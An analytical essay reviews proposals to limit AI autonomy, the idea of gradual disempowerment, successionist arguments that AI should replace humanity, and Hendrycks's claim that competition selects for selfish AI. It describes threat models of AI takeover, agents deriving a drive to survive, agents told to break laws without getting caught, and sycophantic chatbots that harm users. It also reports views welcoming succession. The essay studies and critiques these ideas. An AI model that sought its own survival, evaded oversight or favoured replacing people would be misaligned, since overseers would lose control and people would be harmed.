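Mitchell and colleagues would withhold only the top level of autonomy, at which an agent writes and runs code beyond limits that people have set. At the other levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might create a way to reach outsiders that the developers had not thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another.

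They see no clear benefit in full autonomy, though by their own analysis agents can become more helpful and efficient as they need less guidance. Programmers would lose the most from a strict ban, because an agent finds out whether its code works by running it. Coding agents already do this, usually within limits that people set, so much depends on how tight those limits are. The evidence that risk rises with each level of autonomy is a reasoned classification based on a review of products, news reports and earlier research. The study did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

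The scale also ranks what a program can do rather than how closely people supervise it. An agent that writes code but waits for a person's permission to run it is near the top of the scale, although its user is still what Feng and colleagues call an approver. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve "fully autonomous" for AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They warn that even a weapon that only adapts to its surroundings could be an existential threat if nobody oversaw it. Because definitions vary this much, *Defining AI Agents* could report in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation, although agents were writing and running code every day.

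### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding much more. It divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but cannot move, have no affordances however intelligent they are. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

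It would have two parts. A world model would produce theories to explain what people have observed, and give each theory a probability. An inference machine would then use these theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and there are two theories of how the drug works, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, its overall chance of working is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

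The Scientist AI's main safety feature is that there is only one correct probability for any set of theories, so it would have no choice of answer. A chatbot can choose among many replies, and training may lead it to favour those that please or influence its user. Some predictions can still change the world, as when an election forecast sways voters. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen in a world where the AI did not exist. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not build up a plan.

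People would lose the labour of an agent. A Scientist AI could recommend an experiment, but somebody else would have to run it, and it could not manage a company or repair a website by itself. Bengio and colleagues think science would lose little, because a system can work out which experiment is worth doing from probabilities alone. They would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high. For this to work, it would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking.

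One weakness is that the safety guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit, while any real network will give approximate answers, some of them wrong. The other is that a user could restore the autonomy that the designers removed. A short program could ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would form an agent. Somebody could also ask it how to make a biological weapon, which requires no autonomy in the machine. Bengio and colleagues raise both possibilities themselves and say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. So capability alone can be a threat when the people using it want a catastrophe, like the doomsday cult in Nielsen's example.

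### Superintelligence in one field at a time

Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, would instead restrict what a superintelligence is for. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, he calls for "domain-specific superintelligence" that stays subordinate to humanity forever. He would not let it improve without end or set its own goals. Such a system might diagnose illnesses better than any doctor, but it could not run a hospital. In Aguirre's terms, this gives up generality and much of autonomy but lets intelligence go far beyond the human level.

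Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Customers would lose the convenience of one system that does everything, and discoveries that draw on several fields might come more slowly. But the promise doesn't bind Microsoft's rivals, and customers can switch to them if they sell more capable systems.

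### Why competition favours agents

All four proposals face the objection that agents are more useful than tools, so people will grant autonomy despite the risk. A tool has to wait for its user. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an AI needs one minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. With a check after every step, the task takes three hours and 40 minutes. Without the checks it takes 20 minutes, and the company also saves the checker's wages. An agent can also learn from its mistakes as it works. A company that drops the checks can undercut one that keeps them, so the careful company has to drop them as well or lose business.

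Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes how the pressure to use AI spreads. Students use it for assignments because their classmates do, and programmers adopt it so that others cannot undercut them. Later, a chief executive has to keep up with competitors whose AI makes better decisions faster, and a military commander faces an enemy that has put AI into its command system. As the AI's advice keeps turning out to be good, they may eventually do little more than click "yes, go ahead". Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI that is more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. They cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, vastly more than anyone has invested in it so far.

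Despite this objection, autonomy may still be the source of the danger, although asking each developer to withhold it voluntarily will not work. Autonomy will not necessarily spread, because how much a developer gains from releasing an autonomous system depends partly on who pays for the damage it causes. For example, a system might earn its developer an extra $100 million a year and have a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, which is an expected $500 million a year. A developer that paid for none of the damage would gain by releasing the system, but one that had to pay for all of it would do better to hold the system back.

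The strict liability that Aguirre recommends relies on this effect. It would deter ordinary disasters better than extinction, since no company could pay for the end of humanity and nobody would be left to sue. He accepts that liability is unsuited to the largest risks, so he also wants licences and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties for executives. Courts in one country also could not deter another country's army. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution to such a race. They hope that countries will agree more easily if safer kinds of AI already provide most of the benefits. Formal models of racing can help to show when such cooperation would last.

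### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if every AI system follows their instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Striking nurses, for example, have power because a hospital cannot run without them. As AI takes over the work, people lose this power, and voting and consumer choice become weaker too. Losses in one area make losses in another more likely. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their money to lobby for laws that suit AI-run businesses. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible. That would be an existential catastrophe under the broader definition, even if nobody died.

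Nobody knows whether rights would survive if a state needed almost none of its citizens. Pensioners have plenty of political influence without doing paid work, but their countries depend on the labour of younger voters, many of whom expect to be pensioners one day. The argument assumes that AI will replace human work almost completely, and people would keep some bargaining power as long as a few essential jobs required them.

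Estep sees a parallel between gradual disempowerment and his own thesis of "instrumental succession", which concerns the people who control AI systems. He points out that developers already pursue, on AI's behalf, nearly all the sub-goals that Omohundro and Bostrom expected it to pursue itself. They protect their models from attack and interference, stop competitors from copying them, improve them, make them more efficient, and raise money for chips and electricity. They do this for commercial reasons, and would do so even if the AI had no tendency to preserve itself. As the AI becomes more capable, its developers delegate more of this work to it, and it may eventually hold the power that Omohundro and Bostrom expected it to seize. He compares the process to a self-driving system that learns from a human driver and gradually takes over, until the driver's steering wheel and pedals no longer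 work.

His main evidence is the growing share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. He expects oversight to become hard to maintain once people can no longer follow the work they are reviewing. However, these figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not who sets its goals. A newspaper editor can decide what the paper prints without writing any of the articles. There is good evidence that developers delegate work to AI, but much weaker evidence that control will pass to AI too.

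Unlike the other proposals, Estep's calls for people to merge with AI, and for the major AI systems to merge into one global system so that they stop competing. He also advises against "unnecessary guardrails" on the growth of AI's capabilities. A single system would remove the pressure to race, but it would have no rival to keep it in check, and people might have no way to correct its values if they turned out to be wrong.

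### Whether limits on single systems are enough

In both accounts people hand over power themselves, which supports the claim that the danger comes from what people grant. But neither account requires any single AI system to have much autonomy. A government minister could put every decision to a Scientist AI and always choose the policy it rates most likely to work. The AI would have no goals and take no actions, but the minister would have stopped making decisions. Similarly, an official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one. She is still an approver on the scale of Feng and colleagues, although she can do little more than glance at what she approves.

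The same problem affects the rule against combining three properties. Aguirre suggests linking limited tools into larger systems that would be both general and highly capable, and he relies on human oversight to control those systems. Limits on each tool would not guarantee that people could control the combined system. He also expects that AI would probably displace a huge amount of labour over a period of years, even if no AI had all three properties. A guardrail that blocks dangerous actions would not prevent this, because replacing one more worker is not a dangerous action.

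Limits on single systems still help against sudden takeovers and some kinds of misuse. A gradual loss of control calls for rules about institutions as well, and Estep likewise argues that governments have to regulate companies and states as well as AI systems. For example, a law could require that a judge with time to read the case decide every prison sentence, whatever an AI recommends. This would make the courts slower and more expensive than they could be, so the law's supporters would face the same pressure as a company that checks every step of its agents' work.

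## The claim that replacement by AI is the next stage of evolution

Most of these researchers want to prevent the loss of human control. A smaller group of writers expect AI to succeed humanity as one form of life has followed another, and many of them think people should be glad of it. Critics call them successionists.

### From Butler to the "Worthy Successor"

The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he moved to New Zealand. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as early forms of "mechanical life", and the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were creating their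 own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He did not welcome this, and his letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, though Butler was a satirist and it is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec made the prospect sound attractive by describing intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would eventually take over from their biological parents. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) places Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in an apocalyptic tradition in which upheaval must come before paradise. Their forecasts' resemblance to that tradition may help explain their appeal, but it doesn't make them false.

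Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, he accused Musk of being a speciesist, someone who prefers humans to the digital life forms of the future, according to a New York Times story that Business Insider (2023) summarised. Musk recounted the accusation in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk had fallen out with Page and was describing the origins of a company he was suing, so his account warrants some caution. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a milder version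 of Page's view in his book *Life 3.0*, in which Page calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, repeats that phrase.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. A website promoting e/acc describes "technocapitalistic progress" as inevitable, according to a Business Insider report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024).

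Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, is more selective about what should replace people. In his "Worthy Successor" podcasts, including an interview with Joscha Bach, he asks which "posthuman intelligences" deserve to steer the future. Presumably he would not include an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. He regards permanent human rule as a fantasy and calls it the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

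That phrase appears in a critical essay, *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, which distinguishes two views that often go together. Control successionism is the view that humans should not steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe without humans or animals could be as good as ours or better if its AI systems had experiences of their own. Someone who wants AI to run every government while people live happily accepts only the first view.

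### Sutton's argument in four steps

Richard Sutton gives the most explicit argument that succession is bound to happen. He set it out in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity "a unified point of view that dominates", and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
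3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, it is inevitable that "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes this conclusion much easier to accept, because it would be true even if people connected their brains to computers and stayed in charge. Few would say that AI had replaced humanity in that case. Sutton also told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and that change should be voluntary.

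In *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) said that people can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step". He asked them to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and to prefer decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. In May he lectured at MIT on how to build it. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end because they do not keep learning from experience once they are in use. He proposed an agent that sets its own problems as it goes, like a baby exploring toys, but admitted that nobody yet has the reliable continual learning this would require.

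Sutton has also called AI the next step in the evolution of the universe, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), but he uses "evolution" loosely, as in the evolution of the car, rather than to mean natural selection. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent things understand intelligence and change it on purpose. He added that future AI systems "may not be replicated at all". Without copies or descendants there is no heredity, so Lewontin's conditions would not be met. Sutton's argument does not depend on whether competition between companies already subjects AI to real selection.

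### How well the steps hold

Sutton's first step is a claim about political coordination, not genes or fitness, and political arrangements can change. He is right that humanity has no world government. But restraining one technology only requires agreement on one rule among those able to break it, and rival governments have managed this for some weapons while disagreeing about much else.

Sutton also campaigns against central control of AI, and he would have no need to if such control were impossible. He could answer that failed attempts at control would still do harm. He told Patel that people who insist on their own version of the global future end up in conflict with those who want a different one.

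His second step is stronger than necessary, because superintelligence could arrive without anyone understanding how it works. Natural selection produced human brains without any such understanding, and developers already train models whose inner workings they cannot read. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton had put the chance of something like human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

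However, one of Sutton's reasons for optimism is that people will have designed the successor knowingly, and he loses that reason if nobody understands it. Even his own proposal might not provide that understanding. He thinks the core of a generally intelligent agent could fit into about five pages of code. A programmer who knew that code would understand how the agent learns, but not what it had learned after ten years in the world.

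The third step is plausible as a claim about technology, because nothing suggests that progress has to stop at the human level. Patel gives the example of AlphaGo, which could beat any human player of the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. But "we won't stop" is also a prediction about what people will decide, so it depends on the first step. If governments could enforce a limit, developers would have to stop there.

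The fourth step fits human history poorly. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not control it afterwards, and presidents and billionaires are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. Sutton himself says that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. Power depends on votes, ownership and armies at least as much as on intelligence. These comparisons might not apply to a superintelligence far ahead of everyone, as in Russell's gorilla problem. But before AI reached that point, people would have some choice over how much power to give it.

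David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects power to shift gradually to AI, much as Sutton describes. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he predicts that companies will freeze hiring because they expect better AI workers the following year, and that employees will spend more of their day accepting an AI assistant's suggestions. Yet he denies that the outcome is inevitable. He wants governments to track AI's influence and regulate it, and people to become better at organising to defend their interests.

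It is also hard to show that an outcome is inevitable with an argument that has several steps, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as in Carlsmith's calculation. If each of Sutton's four steps had a 90% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. Succession would then be likely, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance of avoiding it.

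### Does evolution have a next stage?

Evolution by natural selection has no goal and no set sequence of stages, so replacement by AI cannot be its next stage. Some fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes over many generations, because eyes take energy to maintain and were useless there. The fish adapted to the caves without advancing to a higher stage. Living species are also the tips of a branching tree rather than rungs on a ladder, and bacteria have been evolving for as long as the ancestors of humans have. The artist Joost Rekveld, in *darwin among the machines*, doubts the assumption that humans are at the top of this tree.

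A successionist can reply that the pattern is cosmic rather than Darwinian. Sutton describes a sequence in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, some planets give rise to life, and life now produces designed things. Each stage followed the one before it, none had to be anyone's goal, and AI could be next in the same sense.

The reply avoids a mistake about biology but makes the claim much weaker. Anyone can look back and pick out a path that leads to the present, but that path does not show where things will go next. Most of the universe has not followed this one, since nearly all its ordinary matter is still gas and stars. Sutton also sometimes reintroduces a goal. BetaKit reports his claim that part of humanity's "role in the universe" is to create intelligent machines. A role of that kind has to be assigned by someone, and Sutton does not say who assigned it.

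### Whether natural means good

Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts about how the world is do not by themselves imply how it ought to be. Even if AI were certain to replace humanity, people would need a further reason to approve of it.

Some successionists look for that reason in a quantity that seems to increase over time in the universe, such as complexity. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* objects that maximizing these quantities gives absurd results. One standard measure of a text's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could print it. A page of random letters scores higher than a page of Shakespeare, because no program shorter than the page itself can print it. Maximizing this kind of complexity would therefore mean filling the universe with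 noise.

Successionists could give a better answer by starting from an explicit moral premise instead of appealing to nature. They could argue, for example, that happy and creative lives are good whoever lives them. If AI systems could have far better lives than people do, a world of AI might be better than a world of humans. A reader commenting on the same essay imagines somebody in the future who finds an AI more compassionate and intelligent than himself and, regardless of what evolution favours, lets it continue as his descendant instead of having children.

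This avoids Hume's objection, but the argument now needs three other things to be true. AI systems must have experiences that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they will. The successors must also turn out well, which Sutton does not promise. And there must be a reason for humans to disappear, since a world could contain both humans and AI. The same reader would like to see an improved forest, with climbable giant trees and no mosquitoes, but would not replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety is valuable too.

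Sutton argues for a positive attitude by comparing AI to children. He asked in the Wall Street Journal essay whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He also told Patel that people who think the present is good tend to fear change, but that he thinks the present is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was coming. He added that being related to our successors would not be enough either, since the Nazis were human. He wanted people to give AI sound values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents still manage to teach honesty.

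Nor does inevitability give people a reason to hurry. Everyone dies eventually, and people still look both ways before they cross the road.

### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Calling succession inevitable also invites the charge of technological determinism. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan complained that executives describe AI as if it were "a natural force rather than a human choice". He thinks that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". The journalist Garrison Lovely also treats replacement as something companies are doing. The subtitle of his book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), refers to the industry's "Race to Replace Us" and "How to Stop It".

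O'Sullivan describes how a prediction of this kind can help bring about what it predicts. Investors put money into AI companies because superintelligence seems near. Researchers go where the funding is, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. Other approaches to AI then lack funds and staff, so superintelligence seems nearer still. He also argues that, since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That argument is much weaker now that AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic, but his objection to determinism does not depend on it, because somebody has to approve the money for every data centre, however intelligent the machines inside it turn out to be.

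In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) suggests why such ideas spread. He treats ideologies as things that evolve and deliberately leaves aside whether they are true. For example, a developer who worries that his work could end humanity may find it comforting to believe that the end is inevitable or even heroic. A comforting belief can still be true, so this is not evidence against succession, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the belief's popularity among developers as evidence for it.

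Successionists can accept that people make all the decisions and still argue that replacement is inevitable. Every driver is free to avoid a new motorway, yet planners can predict that it will be full at rush hour. Similarly, if each developer gains by continuing while the others continue, their free decisions may add up to a predictable result. Sutton's first step lets him give this reply, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks inevitability is only a story told by executives. But traffic predictions hold only while the rules stay the same. A city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour gets fewer cars, and rules that changed what developers gain could change what they build.

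Sutton can also argue that succession is inevitable given enough time. It has to happen only once, and even a small chance each year that a ban on superintelligence fails would add up, as Cappelen and colleagues warned about oversight. But the same reasoning would make nuclear war inevitable, and few people conclude that they should stop trying to prevent one. A century of delay would matter a great deal to the people who lived during it, and it would give researchers time to reduce the risk.

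### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s as a parallel to racism. It means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Page accused Musk of caring more about humans than about AI that might be sentient. Musk replied at the party, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

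*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the charge more carefully. People who want to slow AI down often say that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent all the good lives that could have followed. That is true of an asteroid, but an AI that replaced humanity might fill the future with other minds, and if those minds had good lives, it is less obvious what the world would have lost. The essay accepts that a delay could be justified on the grounds that AI will not be conscious, or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. But it argues that the usual case relies on neither claim and assumes that human survival comes first.

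Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She objects to replacement by AI because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says biology built into her. She would not let anyone kill or sterilise her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same about humanity.

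She has no objection to gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which apes raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. The llamas might run it better, but the apes would have good reason to object.

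One reader answered that he too has a built-in preference, for hurting people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. This is a fair reply, because having an instinct does not justify acting on it, and people have defended racism as a preference for their own kind. Another reader pointed out that only some instincts undermine a person's other aims. Loving one's family usually harms nobody. But the first reader thought a preference for humans could do harm if it left no room in the world for sentient AI.

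*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* defends something close to Panickssery's position by arguing that people may protect themselves and have goals "just because you have them". A critic of the essay noticed that this argument applies to everyone. The founders of an AI company could use it to justify continuing to build AI, and an AI could use it to justify taking the whole universe.

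One argument against forced replacement requires no preference for humans. Singer's principle gives equal weight to equal interests, and billions of living people have a strong interest in staying alive and deciding whether to have children. Killing or sterilising them would be a grave wrong even if their replacements were happier, just as it would be wrong to kill one family to make room for a happier one. The same principle would forbid cruelty to AI systems if they turned out to be conscious.

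It is weaker if nobody uses force. Suppose over several centuries people freely stopped having children and left the Earth to AI systems they admired. Nobody would have died early or lost a choice, and the change would meet Sutton's condition that it be voluntary. Anyone who still thought this was a terrible loss would need a reason like Panickssery's, that humanity is theirs and they want it to continue.

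## Does market competition select for selfish AI?

Evolution can also be a reason not to fear AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people wrongly connect intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together among humanity's primate ancestors because intelligence helped individuals gain status and leave more offspring. But they saw intelligence as only a means of reaching goals, which "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Asian elephants are intelligent, yet the females live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expected them to have no survival instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

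This reassurance assumes that a drive to survive comes only from evolution, and that AI does not evolve. Omohundro and Bostrom dispute the first assumption, arguing that an agent can also protect itself as a means to its goal. Geoffrey Hinton agreed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that an agent able to set its own sub-goals "will derive this goal" of survival even if nobody gives it that goal. Hendrycks disputes the second assumption, arguing that AI does evolve.

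### How competition could act as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between companies and between armies could become the main force shaping AI systems, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right on both points, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if nobody intends it.

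He applies Lewontin's conditions to AI as follows:

- Variation: An army and a hospital want different things from AI, so developers will make many systems with different goals and abilities.
- Heredity: Developers modify an existing system, imitate a rival's or reuse its training data, so new systems resemble old ones. Hendrycks calls this "retention", because it does not require a system to reproduce.
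- Differential fitness: Customers adopt some systems and abandon others, and developers go on copying and improving the ones that sell.

Web browsers have already evolved in this way. Internet Explorer once dominated, partly because Microsoft stopped people from removing it, but it became slow and insecure, and users left for Google's Chrome. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and now offers Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so the successful design spread even to a competitor's product.

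Browsers improved for their users, but Hendrycks thinks harmful traits can also help an AI system spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Its owner will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose a business could easily switch off one of its AI systems but has built its daily operations around another. When the business cuts costs, it is more likely to keep the system it depends on.

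Hendrycks expects the pressure to grow as people hand over more decisions to AI. In his scenario, companies stop checking an AI's work after months without a mistake, then give it broader tasks and access to bank accounts. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and a new generation takes minutes instead of years. By then, people have little influence over the next generation's traits. A careful developer could still build an AI that puts people first, but systems with fewer ethical constraints would outcompete it.

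As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could read the rules Deep Blue used. Deep learning, in which a system finds its own patterns in data, produced much more capable programs that nobody fully understands. Developers did not want this lack of understanding, but they accepted it to get better performance. The example suggests that competition can spread an unwanted trait that comes with a profitable one, but it does not show that competition will give AI a drive to dominate.

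### What "selfish" means in this argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an organism's or system's own propagation at the expense of others, even without selfish intentions. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, does not know what a cow is, but it makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Similarly, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed often counts as selfish, even if it does not know that the worker exists.

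Hendrycks is mainly concerned with the information that gets copied, which many individuals may share. A worker bee that dies defending its hive helps spread genes it shares with the queen, so its sacrifice is selfish at the level of genes. For a similar reason, he usually calls an AI selfish if it helps other AI systems but not people.

This definition makes it easier to show that competition favours selfish AI, but it makes the result less alarming because harmless technologies can also count as selfish. Word processors, for example, displaced typists in offices around the world without threatening human survival. Hendrycks acknowledges that many evolving things are harmless because they are not agents or cannot exist without people. The danger he describes therefore depends both on selection and on AI systems that can act for themselves and no longer need human help.

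Hendrycks's view also differs from Bostrom's. He expects competition to wear down human influence gradually, until people become a "second-class species". He does not expect an AI whose only goal is making paperclips to take over the world, because it would do badly among rivals that weren't held back by such a goal.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection also produces cooperation. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood to feed group members that have found none. Hendrycks considers the main biological explanations for such behaviour and doubts that any of them would make AI systems protect people.

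Altruism can evolve through kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, this happens when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can have three more, r × b is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. People and AI systems have no common ancestry, so r is about zero and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule. Hendrycks adds that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI, yet still treat cows badly.

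Reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects a favour in return, works only while both have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and an AI far more capable than any human might have as little use for people. Competition between groups can also favour cooperation within each group, but a group made up only of AI systems would probably beat one slowed down by human members. He also doesn't trust AI to discover morality through reason. An AI that became convinced it should maximise happiness might decide to replace humans with happier digital minds, as some successionists would like.

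These explanations leave out that a helpful trait can spread because people reproduce whatever has it. Farmers have sown wheat across much of the world because they want to eat it. Its spread does not depend on the genetic relatedness in Hamilton's rule or on an exchange of favours. People can likewise make more copies of AI systems that serve them well. A reader of *AI and Evolution*, Hendrycks's summary of his paper, also objected that groups of altruistic AI systems can outcompete groups of selfish ones. This is possible, but it would help people only if the systems' altruism extended to them.

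### The remedies Hendrycks proposes

Hendrycks thinks people can counter these pressures. Developers could train an AI to follow a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and build tools to inspect a model's inner workings. AI systems could also band together to stop any one of them from seizing power. He calls this alliance an AI "Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and warns that its members might conspire against people.

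He also wants governments to regulate AI the way they regulate aviation, and countries to cooperate so closely that the pressure to compete disappears. For the next several decades, he would give AI systems no rights and avoid building any that could suffer. Rights would make it harder for people to decide which systems to keep and copy.

None of these measures is reliable alone, so he recommends using many together. By his own argument, though, most would not last without regulation. If an artificial conscience stops an agent from making profitable but dishonest deals, a company that leaves it out will do better than one that installs it. A rule that applied to both companies would remove this advantage.

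### Whether AI evolution resembles breeding

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how closely individuals resemble their parents, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much an individual's success depends on its own traits. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating. An AI model that spreads because it comes installed on every new phone would be another, since its success would have little to do with its own traits.

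AI lineages mix more than those of animals, which inherit their traits from their parents. AI companies borrow ideas from each other, and anyone can build on an openly released model. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing weakens natural selection. But bacteria of different species also exchange genes, as they acknowledge, and this has helped antibiotic resistance spread. If a harmful trait made one company's AI more profitable, copying between companies would let the trait spread faster.

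Natural selection also works mostly through small random changes, while engineers can replace a whole design at once. An aircraft designer can use physics to predict how a new wing will perform instead of trying thousands of random ones. Developers therefore have a chance to remove a bad trait from an AI in a single step, or to introduce one, so their goals matter most.

For this reason, Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions apply whether a harsh winter or a farmer determines which sheep leave offspring. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI is subject to natural selection. He then predicts that AI will be selfish because natural selection in the narrow meaning, where nobody chooses, has made so many wild animals selfish.

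Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and differences in fitness, yet in many breeds it has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Breeders made these dogs gentle and obedient by breeding from the friendliest animals and killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating. Breeders' liking for floppy ears also explains why a cocker spaniel's genes for them were copied, so there is no need to describe those genes as manipulating people into copying them.

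By this standard, AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing and reproducing in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping complete control over their reproduction.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that people select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive and even "sycophantic". It also cites harmful cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions and some users became psychotic or killed themselves. Selecting AI this way can therefore make it dangerous without making it seek power. Pugs have trouble breathing because buyers like flat faces. Similarly, some users may prefer a chatbot that always agrees with them.

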